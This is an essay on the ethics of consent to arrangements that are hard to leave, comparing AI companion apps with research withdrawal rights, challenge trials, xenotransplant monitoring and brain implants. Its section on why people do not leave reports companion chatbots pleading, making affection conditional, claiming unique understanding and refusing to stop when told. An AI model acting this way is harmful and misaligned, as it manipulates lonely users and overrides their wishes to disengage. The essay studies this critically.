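# Consent to AI-managed arrangements that are hard to leave

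## What valid consent requires and what makes an arrangement hard to leave

An AI-managed arrangement is a relationship, commitment or environment in which an AI system sets or adjusts the terms or day-to-day conduct. The best-known kind is the AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Joining one usually takes a few minutes. Leaving can be harder because the provider (the company that runs the service) may put obstacles in the way, quitting may cost money or cause grief, or the person may have changed so much that they no longer want to leave. Ethicists and lawmakers have to decide what makes a person's consent to such an arrangement valid, both at the start and while it lasts. Most of the rules they draw on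 come from medicine and research on human subjects.

In an invented case, a 24-year-old named Ruth has just moved to a city where she knows nobody. She installs a companion app, ticks the box under the terms of service and chats with it in the evenings, which helps. A few months later she is sending it dozens of messages a day and has let a couple of friendships lapse. After a year she wants to stop. She deletes the app, reinstalls it four days later, then deletes and reinstalls it again, and she is still using it.

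Real users describe much the same. One anonymised case in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) is of someone who relied on a single companion chatbot for more than a year, through a period of isolation, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. That person did leave, after an update made the chatbot colder, and grieved. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) includes a teenager who had deleted the Character.AI app "countless times" and went back to it "whenever I'm feeling low". In about 36 other posts, 11% of the total, users asked for advice on how to quit. Ruth isn't typical, though. Of the 1,506 Reddit posts about AI companionship covered in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), 71% mention no harms and 9.5% report emotional dependence or addiction.

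### The parts of consent

Bioethicists usually split informed consent into five parts, which Beauchamp and Faden (1995) list in *Informed Consent* as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. For Ruth, disclosure would mean that the provider told her the material facts, those a reasonable person needs to choose among the alternatives. Comprehension means that she understood them. Competence, or capacity, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision, and nothing suggests that Ruth lacked it when she signed up. Voluntariness means that nobody coerced or manipulated her. Consent, or authorisation, means that she intentionally gives permission and knows she is giving it.

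Professionals easily overlook authorisation. When Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing, and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. Most seemed to think it meant giving the patient information. Beauchamp and Faden trace part of the confusion to the term's two meanings. In one, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person intentionally authorises something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the other, it is any approval that counts as effective under an institution's rules. Consent can meet one definition but not the other. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise a treatment without giving legally valid consent. Ruth's tick in the box probably has the opposite problem, since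 it may well satisfy the rules but is poor evidence that she understood anything.

The standard text on voluntariness is the Belmont Report (1979), a statement of research ethics that a US national commission wrote for the federal health department. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to get compliance. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward "or other overture". The commission admitted that it could not say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins, but added that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable, as a lonely newcomer to a city may be.

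Disclosing the psychological effects of AI companions is difficult because little is known about them yet. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use with loneliness and dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. This ignorance does not by itself invalidate consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that ethicists accept consent to a treatment whose side effects science has not discovered. But a provider has interaction data that outside researchers mostly cannot get. If it can see from its own logs how many users try to quit and fail, it can no longer cite scientific uncertainty as a reason not to disclose this.

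### Consent as an act and as a continuing state

Some consent covers a single event, such as an operation, but with an AI companion there is something to consent to every day. The standard view in medicine is that a patient's earlier consent to a long treatment does not settle whether she consents now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a capable adult is normally impermissible without her consent, even if she agreed to it repeatedly before changing her mind. Bioethicists also disapprove of carte blanche consent, in which a patient approves in advance whatever the doctor thinks fit, and want patients to make decisions as they arise. Research participants have a right to withdraw at any time.

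Continuing consent matters most when the person understood little at the start. Ruth could not know in January what a year with a companion would be like, and some experiences change what a person values in ways that no briefing conveys. Several philosophers accept the initial consent anyway, if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, or knew how little she understood and chose to go ahead. That seems reasonable, since otherwise nobody could consent to anything new. But such consent is easier to defend if the person can withdraw it once she knows more.

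Nobody asks Ruth each morning whether she still agrees, so her continuing consent, if she gives any, is silent. Silence can count as consent. By convention, a patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented. Defenders of opt-out schemes, such as organ donation by default, argue that silence is compatible with a person's sovereignty over her own body when opting out remains easy, a condition that arrangements that are hard to leave do not meet.

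### Four reasons people do not leave

Obstruction is the plainest way an arrangement becomes hard to leave. Somebody, usually the provider, makes leaving harder than it needs to be, perhaps with a buried cancel button or a chatbot that pleads. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described messages in which the companion professed to need them, made its love conditional on their investment, or claimed that only it could truly understand them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure "him" of her love. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, a user told a companion to stop and it replied that it would carry on. In a case like this, Ruth's judgement is intact, and she knows she wants to go. Obstruction undermines voluntariness and also keeps her refusal from having any effect, so she can no longer withdraw her authorisation.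 The Belmont commissioners gave manipulation "through the controlling influence of a close relative" as an example of undue influence. A provider that addresses Ruth through a simulated partner she has had for a year comes fairly close to that.

Dependence is reliance that makes stopping distressing or crowds out the rest of life. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* identifies it by what users put second to the chatbot, such as one user's sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Willpower alone has had mixed results. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), 13 Reddit entries described simply cutting down or stopping as helpful and 15 described it as unhelpful. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but the mixed results fit Ruth's four-day absences. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show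 signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is roughly a million of 700 million weekly users.

It is less obvious which part of consent a person's dependence threatens. Ruth may be able to weigh the decision well at noon but not at midnight, so her capacity is intermittent rather than absent. Voluntariness suffers too, though the Belmont definitions of coercion and undue influence fit badly because both require another person who threatens or entices. The fit improves if the provider tuned the app to produce dependence, because Beauchamp and Faden rule out agreement under "influences that engineer the outcome". If the dependence grew out of Ruth's loneliness and nobody encouraged it, it is hard to name a person who controls her.

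An arrangement can also become hard to leave by changing what a person values. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes how a companion that is always available and centred on the user's needs may make the friction and compromise of human relationships feel less worthwhile. Suppose this happens to Ruth and she stops wanting to leave. Her consent then looks excellent, as she has a year's experience, nobody is pressing her, and she sincerely says yes. The weak point is authorisation, since the arrangement helped shape the values that lead her to say yes. Her understanding on the first day was also limited, because she could not have known what she would come to care about.

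The last reason is that the person has less to leave for. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* reported spending more time with companions at the expense of friends and offline activities. Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, ask whether anyone can meaningfully consent to an AI relationship when for many "the alternative is nothing at all". Philosophers call this a "no choice" situation, and consent can still be valid in one. For example, a sick person whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can validly consent to the drug. One proposal is that a lack of options undermines voluntariness only when the offer itself unfairly took the options away, as "your money or your life" does. By that test Ruth could consent in her first week, because the app did not make her lonely. A year later, her consent may no longer be valid. If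 her friends stopped calling because she spent her evenings with the app, the arrangement has removed some of the options she would need to refuse it. Whether it did so unfairly depends a good deal on how hard the provider pushed her to keep using it.

### What staying proves

A provider might answer all this by pointing out that Ruth is free to go and hasn't gone. How much does that prove? Write S for the value to her of staying, O for the value of life outside, and C for the exit cost, which is everything she must give up or endure in order to leave. She stays whenever

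S > O − C.

Lost friendships could either lower O or raise C in the formula, but not both. Here they lower O. The points below are an arbitrary unit for how good a year is by her own standards.

| | S | O | C | O − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A year on, leaving is painful | 40 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| A year on, friends have drifted away | 40 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| A year on, both | 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |

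Ruth stays in every row. In the first month, that is good evidence of approval, because leaving is painless and she would stay only if she valued the app above the 50 points she could have without it. When leaving is painful, an observer who sees her stay learns only that S is above 30, and she would be 10 points better off outside if leaving were painless. When her friends have drifted away but leaving is painless, she stays for a good reason, since 40 is more than 35, but she is 10 points worse off than before she installed the app. If her friends have drifted away and leaving is also painful, her life with the app could sink almost to 15 before she left.

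An exit right, meaning an enforceable guarantee that a person can leave, lowers C. If pain is all that holds Ruth, cutting C to zero would get her out. It wouldn't help if the problem is that her friends have gone, because C is already zero in that case. Somebody would have to raise O instead.

The time frame also matters, because the grief of leaving comes once, at the start, while the benefits arrive slowly. In the row where leaving is painful, staying is worth 120 points over three years and leaving is worth 150 − 20 = 130, so Ruth should leave. The break-even point is two years. Over one month, staying is worth about 3.3 points and leaving about 4.2 − 20, or nearly −16, so someone who decides month by month never leaves. This may partly explain why some people reinstall the app on a bad evening.

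The inequality assumes that people act on their own valuations, but dependence can stop them from doing so. If we count the craving as part of C, the formula will fit whatever Ruth does and so explain nothing.

### Wanting less because less is available

All of this took S as given, but a person's sense of what is worth having can shift with what she can get. The usual starting point for this problem is Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes, so he declares them sour. Elster calls a preference that has shrunk to fit the available options an adaptive preference. In the title chapter, he uses this idea to criticize utilitarians who judge an outcome by how far it satisfies people's wants. On their theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does not make him worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them, so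 his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Richard Holton adds in his preface to the 2016 edition that if wants adapted without limit, any treatment would satisfy them, and no one could use satisfaction to decide what to do.

A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have seems rational, so Elster needs a way to distinguish him from the fox. He says that the fox's preference changes without the fox noticing. Elster (1986), *The Market and the Forum*, adds that the source of an adaptive preference lies outside the person, which detracts from autonomy. Colburn (2011), *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster's conclusion but finds the reasoning incomplete. An unconscious origin can't be what is wrong with a preference, because people come to want food and sleep unconsciously and nobody thinks worse of those wants. Colburn instead points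 to covert influence, meaning that the person necessarily does not see the true explanation of an adaptive preference. This suggests a test for Ruth. If she says that human friends are too much work, someone could tell her that she began to think so in the month when her friends stopped calling. If she considers that and still prefers the app, her preference looks much more like the Stoic's.

In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader worries that defining an adaptive preference as a failure of autonomy gives outsiders an excuse to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their companions supported their mental health and made them more confident and less anxious. An observer who dismisses this as an adaptive preference may be right, or may not be listening. Khader suggests defining adaptive preferences by well-being instead. For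 Ruth, that would mean looking at her sleep, work and company rather than at how her desires formed. This is easier to check and more respectful, but somebody still has to decide what counts as well-being, and Ruth may not accept their answer.

### Two starting points

Some people think capable adults may bind themselves as they like. They can quote John Stuart Mill: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." On this view, if Ruth's first yes was informed and free, she was entitled to take the risk that leaving would be hard, and a law against such arrangements treats her as a child. Binding oneself can also be useful. A patient who writes an advance directive binds her later self to decisions about her treatment, and that choice can be entirely autonomous.

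Others hold that some terms are void no matter who agrees to them. Nobody can sell herself into slavery or permanently sign away her vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may be true of joining a clinical trial one cannot leave, or giving up the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. One argument for this view is that a person who cannot leave is under someone else's arbitrary control, even if she once agreed to it. One objection is that voiding the term also overrides her decision, supposedly for her own good. Bioethics has no settled theory of which consent rights a person may waive.

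Much of the dispute stems from whether consent is an act or a continuing state. If a valid act of consent can settle the matter, Ruth's earlier consent can bind her now. Someone who thinks consent has to last will want to know what she thinks now, particularly as she has another year of experience. Ruth's case is awkward for both views because she never promised to stay. There is no term for a court to strike out, and anyone who defends her freedom to bind herself has to admit that she never chose to.

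## Medical studies that limit the right to withdraw

Medical researchers mostly agree that someone who consents to a study can later change her mind and leave without giving a reason. The first version of this right was much narrower. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, left the subject "at liberty to bring the experiment to an end" only if he had reached a physical or mental state in which going on seemed impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this with later practice, which attaches no such condition. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, participants may withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal". The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, lets them stop at any time without a penalty or the loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to.

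Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, argue that this right is harder to justify than it looks. The common law already forbids researchers from holding people by force, so the right adds only freedom from penalty. Adults do without that freedom in much of life, as when they buy non-refundable air tickets or pay a charge for cashing in a two-year deposit early. It isn't obvious why a participant who knowingly agreed to a penalty should be exempt from it.

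One common argument for the right to withdraw is that participants are doing a favour and may stop whenever they like. But a man who volunteers to help a friend move a bureau shouldn't let go halfway down the stairs. Another argument is that consent has to last as long as the activity does, as it must in sex. Schaefer and Wertheimer reply with the example of a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds by 1 June or pay a penalty. He may finish the beds only because of the penalty, and nobody thinks that voids the contract. Anyone who treats consent as a continuing state therefore has to explain why a given arrangement is more like sex than like the furniture contract.

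Schaefer and Wertheimer give five reasons for protecting the right to withdraw from research. Investigators know far more about a trial than participants do, and consent forms don't close that gap. The burdens vary so much between people that even a careful volunteer may find them worse than she could have foreseen. Researchers can recruit extra people in case some drop out, but participants can't insure themselves against a miserable trial. Most societies protect people's bodies more strictly than their property. The right also helps the public trust research. Some of this reasoning applies outside medicine. American law gives people who buy from a door-to-door salesman three days to cancel, and he can't offer them a discount to waive that right.

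The first three reasons also apply to Ruth, the companion app user. She knew less than the provider, she could not foresee the burden, and losing a year would harm her more than losing one customer would harm the provider. But she undergoes no medical procedure, and no research programme depends on her trust. Her claim to leave without penalty therefore looks weaker than a trial participant's but stronger than an airline passenger's.

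Chwang (2008) argues that people may sometimes waive the right to withdraw, or agree to pay if they use it. Schaefer and Wertheimer give an example that favours him. Patients badly want an experimental treatment, but the trial is worthless unless they fill in questionnaires for a year after the last dose. The researchers ask for a deposit, which they return when the last questionnaire arrives. During that year nobody is doing anything to the patients' bodies and the burden is predictable, so the five reasons have little force.

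As an argument against allowing waivers, Schaefer and Wertheimer compare the right to withdraw to the minimum wage, which would be useless if employers could hire only people who waived it. Participants can't bargain over a consent form, so researchers could demand a waiver from everyone. Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether waivers should be allowed. The minimum-wage comparison seems to fit companion apps better than the case for waivers does, because nobody negotiates terms of service.

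### Quarantine after deliberate infection

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. Britain ran the first one with the virus that causes COVID-19. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, 36 adults aged 18 to 30 took part from March 2021. They received the virus through the nose and then spent at least 14 days in quarantine. They could go home once nose and throat swabs on two consecutive days showed no virus. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that each volunteer had a single room at the Royal Free Hospital in London, kept at low air pressure so that contaminated air could not escape.

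A volunteer who leaves an infection study early may infect people who never agreed to take part. She may also fall seriously ill with nobody monitoring her. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes both risks. The danger to others is the better reason for keeping her in. Mill's principle that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies does not entitle her to infect other people. Schaefer and Wertheimer also allow that the right to withdraw may have an exception when leaving would threaten someone's health.

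According to the University of Oxford's *Quarantine Information Sheet* (2022), volunteers in a separate challenge study stayed in quarantine for at least 17 days but were free to withdraw at any time. If they withdrew during quarantine, the team would stop all research procedures, offer to continue the safety checks, and "very strongly" encourage them to stay until they were no longer contagious. Anyone who insisted on leaving would go home in private transport. Public-health law, rather than the consent form, then required them to isolate, and the researchers had to report them to the national contact-tracing service.

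She might also lose access to Ronapreve, a rescue treatment, if she left before she was scheduled to receive it. Schaefer and Wertheimer don't count the loss of an experimental treatment as a penalty, since a participant was never otherwise entitled to it, but that argument is less convincing when the researchers gave her the disease.

Imperial College London's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a newer trial, now under way, with up to 38 vaccinated adults. A research ethics committee approved it on 7 July 2026, according to Imperial's *Ethical and safety considerations*. Imperial's *Upcoming quarantines* (2026) lists one group as due to enter quarantine on 25 November and leave on 7 December. Volunteers who escape infection can go home eight days after receiving the virus. Those who catch it are "required to stay" until at least the tenth day, yet they too are free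 to withdraw at any time. The team strongly encourages volunteers who withdraw to remain in quarantine, and advises those who won't to isolate at home. "Required" seems to mean a condition of taking part, since the information sheet mentions no power to detain volunteers and no legal duty to isolate.

The remaining ways to keep a volunteer in quarantine are money and persuasion. A volunteer who completes the study earns £3,935, of which £3,370 is for the quarantine stay. Imperial says it pays people for the time they have spent in the study. If it spread the quarantine money evenly over the 13 days from admission to the tenth day after infection, leaving two days early would cost a volunteer about £520. If it paid only those who finished, leaving early would cost the whole £3,370. Schaefer and Wertheimer would accept either scheme because, in their view, a painter who abandons a portrait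 halfway has no claim to half the fee. But both sums are exit costs, and the larger one could keep a volunteer in quarantine when she badly wants to leave.

Schaefer and Wertheimer are warier of persuasion, which can turn into something like bullying when one side has more knowledge and status. A challenge volunteer is in a weak position to resist it. She isn't allowed to leave her room, and the study team are the only people she meets face to face. Presumably for scientific reasons, they usually don't tell her whether she is infected until the seventh day, and they take away her lateral flow tests before she can read them. If she wants to leave on the fourth day, she may not know whether she would endanger anyone.

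In other ways, Imperial treats consent as ongoing. If important new information about the virus emerges, the doctor discusses it with each volunteer, and those who continue sign an updated form. If a volunteer loses the capacity to consent, the research procedures stop. A volunteer who withdraws can have unanalysed samples destroyed, but Imperial keeps the data it has already recorded.

*Ethical requirements for human challenge studies*, a review of the published arguments, identified the meaning of the right to withdraw as one of three especially sensitive issues in these trials. There is a decent case for keeping the right intact even here. Adults are allowed to do many things that will foreseeably harm them, and outside research, health authorities confine people only in extreme circumstances. Researchers can decline to run a study if a withdrawal would be disastrous. If they go ahead,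 they can be frank beforehand about the worst parts, pay participants to finish and try to talk them out of leaving. The British rules are close to this approach. With a deadlier virus, though, it would rule out studies that might save many lives.

### What the ethics committee changed

*UK Research Ethics Committee's review of the global first SARS-CoV-2 human infection* (Davies, 2021) describes how the national Health Research Authority set up a special committee of experts and lay members to review the first British study. This meant the volunteers didn't have to rely on the researchers' word that the risk and confinement were justified. The committee members prepared by debating whether such trials are inherently unethical and by reviewing a dummy application.

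The committee thought the first study, meant to find the right dose of virus, had "extremely limited, if any, value" by itself. It could be acceptable only if it led to useful later studies, so the members asked exactly what researchers would learn from those, and whether they could learn the same things by following people who had caught the virus naturally. The members also worried that intensive care might not have room for a volunteer who became very ill during a surge. The researchers agreed not to infect any group until a panel of local critical-care leaders had confirmed there was capacity.

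The members found the original consent procedures inadequate and required a new sequence. Staff first explained the key facts, then went through the information sheet in detail. The volunteer took a break to think and to ask other people. She then took a quiz to show she understood, and signed a form that listed each item separately. The team had to record the whole process on audio or video. A quiz can show that a volunteer knows she will spend two weeks alone, but it can't show that she knows what that will be like.

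The committee wasn't fully independent of the researchers. One member helped them improve the consent process and then took only a limited part in the debate. Davies admits that working so closely with applicants could look like collusion, and that reasonable people may think the committee reached the wrong decision. But the committee recorded dissent and sent the application back for changes before approving it.

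### Monitoring for life after a pig transplant

Surgeons have begun to transplant pig kidneys and hearts into people (xenotransplantation). Because a pig virus could lie hidden in a recipient and later spread to others, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends monitoring recipients for life. Monitoring may still be needed after the organ is removed, according to *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*. The FDA also advises recipients not to donate blood or tissue, and gives the same advice to family members and others repeatedly exposed to a recipient's body fluids, though they never joined a trial.

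Pig kidney transplants are the furthest along, and the FDA has approved several small trials for adults with kidney failure who face a very long wait for a human kidney or whose immune systems would reject most human kidneys. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*, a 2026 consensus statement from the International Xenotransplantation Association, recommends that trials exclude people who can't keep to intensive monitoring. This restriction on entry may reflect how little power researchers have to stop participants from leaving. Before the trials, patients who received pig kidneys at one hospital went home without any infection from the pig. That is encouraging, but it can't rule out a virus that takes years to appear.

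*Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* describes a dispute among bioethicists over how binding the monitoring should be. Entwistle and colleagues, and Hawthorne, want follow-up that recipients cannot waive, because nobody knows how long pig viruses stay hidden or how easily they spread. Bobier and co-authors object that the right to withdraw is a fundamental principle of medical ethics, but they take seriously the danger that a recipient who stops monitoring could expose others before anyone notices the infection.

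Volunteers in challenge trials commit for a known number of days, but a 40-year-old xenotransplant recipient may be agreeing to four decades of tests. *Xenotransplantation* expresses doubt that anyone can give meaningful consent to that, given that research standards let participants leave at any time. *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation* discusses the therapeutic misconception, the belief that a trial exists to benefit the participant when its main purpose is to produce knowledge. It is common among severely ill people who have run out of standard treatments. Their illness also gives them a strong reason to promise whatever the trial requires and put off thinking about the later decades.

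### Whether anyone can enforce the promise

Suppose a recipient feels well after five years and stops coming in for blood tests. Her doctors can call and ask her to come back, but there seems to be little else they can do. Schaefer and Wertheimer point out that American law does not ordinarily force people to perform a specific act they have contracted to do. A court might award compensation for breach of contract, but it would have difficulty pricing the risk of a virus that may not exist. Professional codes forbid her doctors from withholding treatment until she complies. Taking a deposit, as in the questionnaire example, is harder to defend here because the tests involve her body and go on for decades.

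Public-health law is the obvious fallback. In Oxford's 2022 study, it provided authority that the consent form could not, but the infection there was known. The pig-organ recipient is refusing the tests that would reveal an infection, so the authorities may have no grounds to act until somebody falls ill. Some people have proposed a Ulysses contract, in which the recipient asks others in advance to override her later refusal. *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* calls such proposals contested, particularly when parents sign for a child.

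The same article recommends that trial protocols separate withdrawal from research from the clinical and public-health duties that continue afterwards. A recipient could then refuse the extra biopsies and questionnaires done for research and keep only the checks that protect other people. It also recommends that the sponsor and the hospital agree on a funded plan before anyone enrols, so that monitoring continues if the trial closes or the sponsor pulls out. These measures are sensible because monitoring is easier to keep up for forty years if it involves few tests and the clinic stays open. However, they don't make the promise enforceable, and a consent form that implies they do misleads the patient.

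### Safeguards that need an outside reviewer

A companion provider could adopt some of these protections on its own. If it imposed a waiting period on users who wanted to leave, it could set the last day in advance. It could also let Ruth stop the conversations at once while she dealt with her subscription and her data, much as a challenge volunteer can refuse the research swabs while staying in her room. Users could check whether the provider had kept these commitments.

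A provider could not so easily test its users' understanding by itself, because it has a strong incentive to make a quiz about dependence easy. Even in the British study, where the scientists had public backing, the committee rejected their consent procedures. The reason for restricting exit needs an independent judge even more. Ruth infects nobody by deleting an app, so a provider that delayed her would have to argue that the delay was for her own good, while it went on earning money from her. An ethics committee could ask whether that was true and whether something less restrictive would work as well. The law requires medical researchers to go before such a committee before they recruit anyone, but a company launching a companion app does not ordinarily have to.

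## Brain implants that change the patient who must judge them

An ethics committee can make sure a volunteer knows what researchers will do to her. It can do less when the treatment alters her mood, her judgement or what she cares about, because she will then assess the treatment with a mind it has changed. Brain implants show this problem unusually clearly because doctors can sometimes reverse the change by adjusting a setting.

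### A patient who was competent only when bedridden

Deep brain stimulation can relieve severe Parkinson's disease by sending current from an implanted generator through electrodes in the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who became manic three years after the surgery. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and insight returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic.

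That left him a choice between living in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, and living on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move reasonably well and look after himself. The doctors had to decide which state to ask him in. They judged him competent when he was not being stimulated, and in that state he chose the stimulation and the ward. He went there under a legal commitment, in accordance with his wishes.

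Asking him with the stimulation off seems right. He might well have given the same answer while manic, but his doctors would have learned very little from it. The unstimulated state wasn't neutral either. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* lists low mood and anxiety among the symptoms of Parkinson's disease that can distort how a patient evaluates his condition and the likely results of treatment. A man who cannot get out of bed may be too ready to accept anything that would get him up. But he knew better than anyone what being bedridden was like, and he had lived in both states.

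The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. He may instead have chosen stimulation because he wanted to walk.

It is harder to say how long his consent lasts. Once he is manic again, he lacks the capacity to review his decision, so consent he gave once, while clear-headed, could keep him on the ward for years. His doctors could turn the stimulation down from time to time and ask him again. He would be bedridden each time, but he would be able to withdraw his consent. Nobody can do the same for Ruth, the companion app user, because no setting would return her to how she was in her first week.

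The later article *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) argues that a change of identity is not in itself a wrong. The patient's "narrative" identity changes, meaning his values, habits, social roles and idea of himself, but he does not literally become someone else. A divorce or the death of a spouse can change narrative identity too. The ethical question, in the article's view, is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. But a patient may find it very liberating while he is manic, so his answer depends a good deal on when someone asks him.

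### A seizure warning that one patient wanted to keep

The American company NeuroVista made a brain implant to warn people with epilepsy of coming seizures. It monitored the brain but did not stimulate it. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of the implant in adults in Melbourne who had between two and 12 disabling seizures a month. Surgeons laid electrodes on the surface of the brain and connected them to a unit in the chest. According to the medical news site MDedge, the company used machine learning to fit an algorithm to each patient's recordings. A hand-held device showed a blue, white or red light for low, moderate or high risk of a seizure.

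One of the 15 participants was Rita Leggett, who was 49 and had been having about three seizures a month. When the device warned her, she took a dose of an anti-seizure drug, and during the trial she did not have a single seizure, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. She could drive and see people. "We became one," she says of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

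In 2013 she learned that NeuroVista had run out of money. Her husband offered to buy the implant, but the company refused, partly because it contained proprietary parts (Saver and Saver, 2026, *Neural Implants*). Surgeons took it out and her seizures came back. Nobody offered her counselling. When a journalist visited her more than six years later, she wept and said, "I miss my device."

The people running the trial were sympathetic and let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could. Its battery lasted only three years, and no company would be there to help if a lead broke or the site became infected. She presumably signed a form for the second operation as well as the first. If so, she did it in a "no choice" situation, which a company had created by giving her something she came to depend on and then ceasing to support it.

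Her reaction was not typical. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the participants. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one of them said of the device, "it became me". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth became depressed because the device was "always beeping and always red". Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, describes a similar experience in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* Her device correctly warned of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She hated it and was relieved when it was removed.

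Other implants may not have such effects. Neuroscience News' *Epilepsy Brain Implant Does Not Transform Patients’ Sense of Self or Personality* describes a study that followed 12 patients for two years. Their implants responded to brain activity by stimulating the brain, and neither the patients nor their families noticed a change in who the patients were. This may be partly because the device gives its user no warnings to act on.

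### Whether the first yes covers removal

In 2023, Gilbert published a case report on Leggett with the ethicist Marcello Ienca and others. According to the Star-Telegram, they argued that removing the implant violated her right to physical and mental integrity under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter does not govern an American company's trial in Melbourne, so this is better read as a moral argument. Ienca compared the removal to taking out someone's organ without consent. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, say that the removal interrupted her sense of agency and self, and that the rules leave unclear what sponsors and investigators owe patients after a trial.

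The comparison with an organ holds only partly, because an implant, unlike a kidney, needs a manufacturer to keep it working. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether companies should keep property rights in a device that has become part of a person's body, but ownership alone would have left Leggett with an implant whose battery was about to run out.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, think a participant like her can validly agree at the start to have the device put in and later taken out. But they think her agreement to removal can lose its authority once the device has become part of how she acts, because she has since learned what living with it is like. They answer the objection that she bound herself in advance by arguing that doctors do not normally enforce an advance directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind. Leggett was competent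 throughout, unlike the Dutch patient in his manic state.

Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask for consent again at several points, such as when the participant has learned to use the device reliably, when it starts to affect her daily life and when the end of the trial approaches. They also want consent forms to say that leaving the research does not automatically mean losing the implant. Under their proposal, a participant should normally be able to keep a device that has become part of her, but it can be removed when nobody can support it safely. Because NeuroVista was bankrupt, Leggett's implant might well have been removed under this proposal too, though with the psychological support that she never had.

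Somebody therefore has to set money aside before the trial begins, as with pig-organ recipients. Saver and Saver recommend holding the money in escrow, because they expect abandoned patients in the United States to get little help from tort law, contract law or the federal research rules. In one trial they describe, the sponsor stopped testing implants for severe depression when patients with active stimulation did no better than a control group. Forty-four participants thought the implant had helped them and asked to keep it. The sponsor had agreed to pay for removal or for rechargeable batteries, but some participants could not afford the maintenance and further surgery.

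Better disclosure at the start would not have solved this. Saver and Saver cite a study in which, only days or weeks after consenting, about a third of participants could not remember any discussion of post-trial access. New users of an AI companion, which its maker can also withdraw, probably think even less about how the arrangement might end.

### Choosing what one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of making a rational choice breaks down in cases like these. A person would normally estimate how good and how likely each outcome is, then pick the option with the best expected value. Some experiences teach what a person could not have known beforehand. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot work out how much she will like it. That hardly matters with durian, but having a first child, or becoming a vampire (Paul's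 invented example), may also change what she wants. Even if she could predict how happy she would be afterwards, she would still have to decide whether to go by her current preferences or the ones she would acquire.

Leggett faced both difficulties before her operation. The Dutch patient had tried both states, so he faced mainly the second. Zhao and Lin point out that serious illness, childbirth and mastectomy can be transformative too. If Paul's argument made consent invalid in such cases, hardly anyone could validly consent to major surgery. Paul's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why some choices are hard than as a test of consent.

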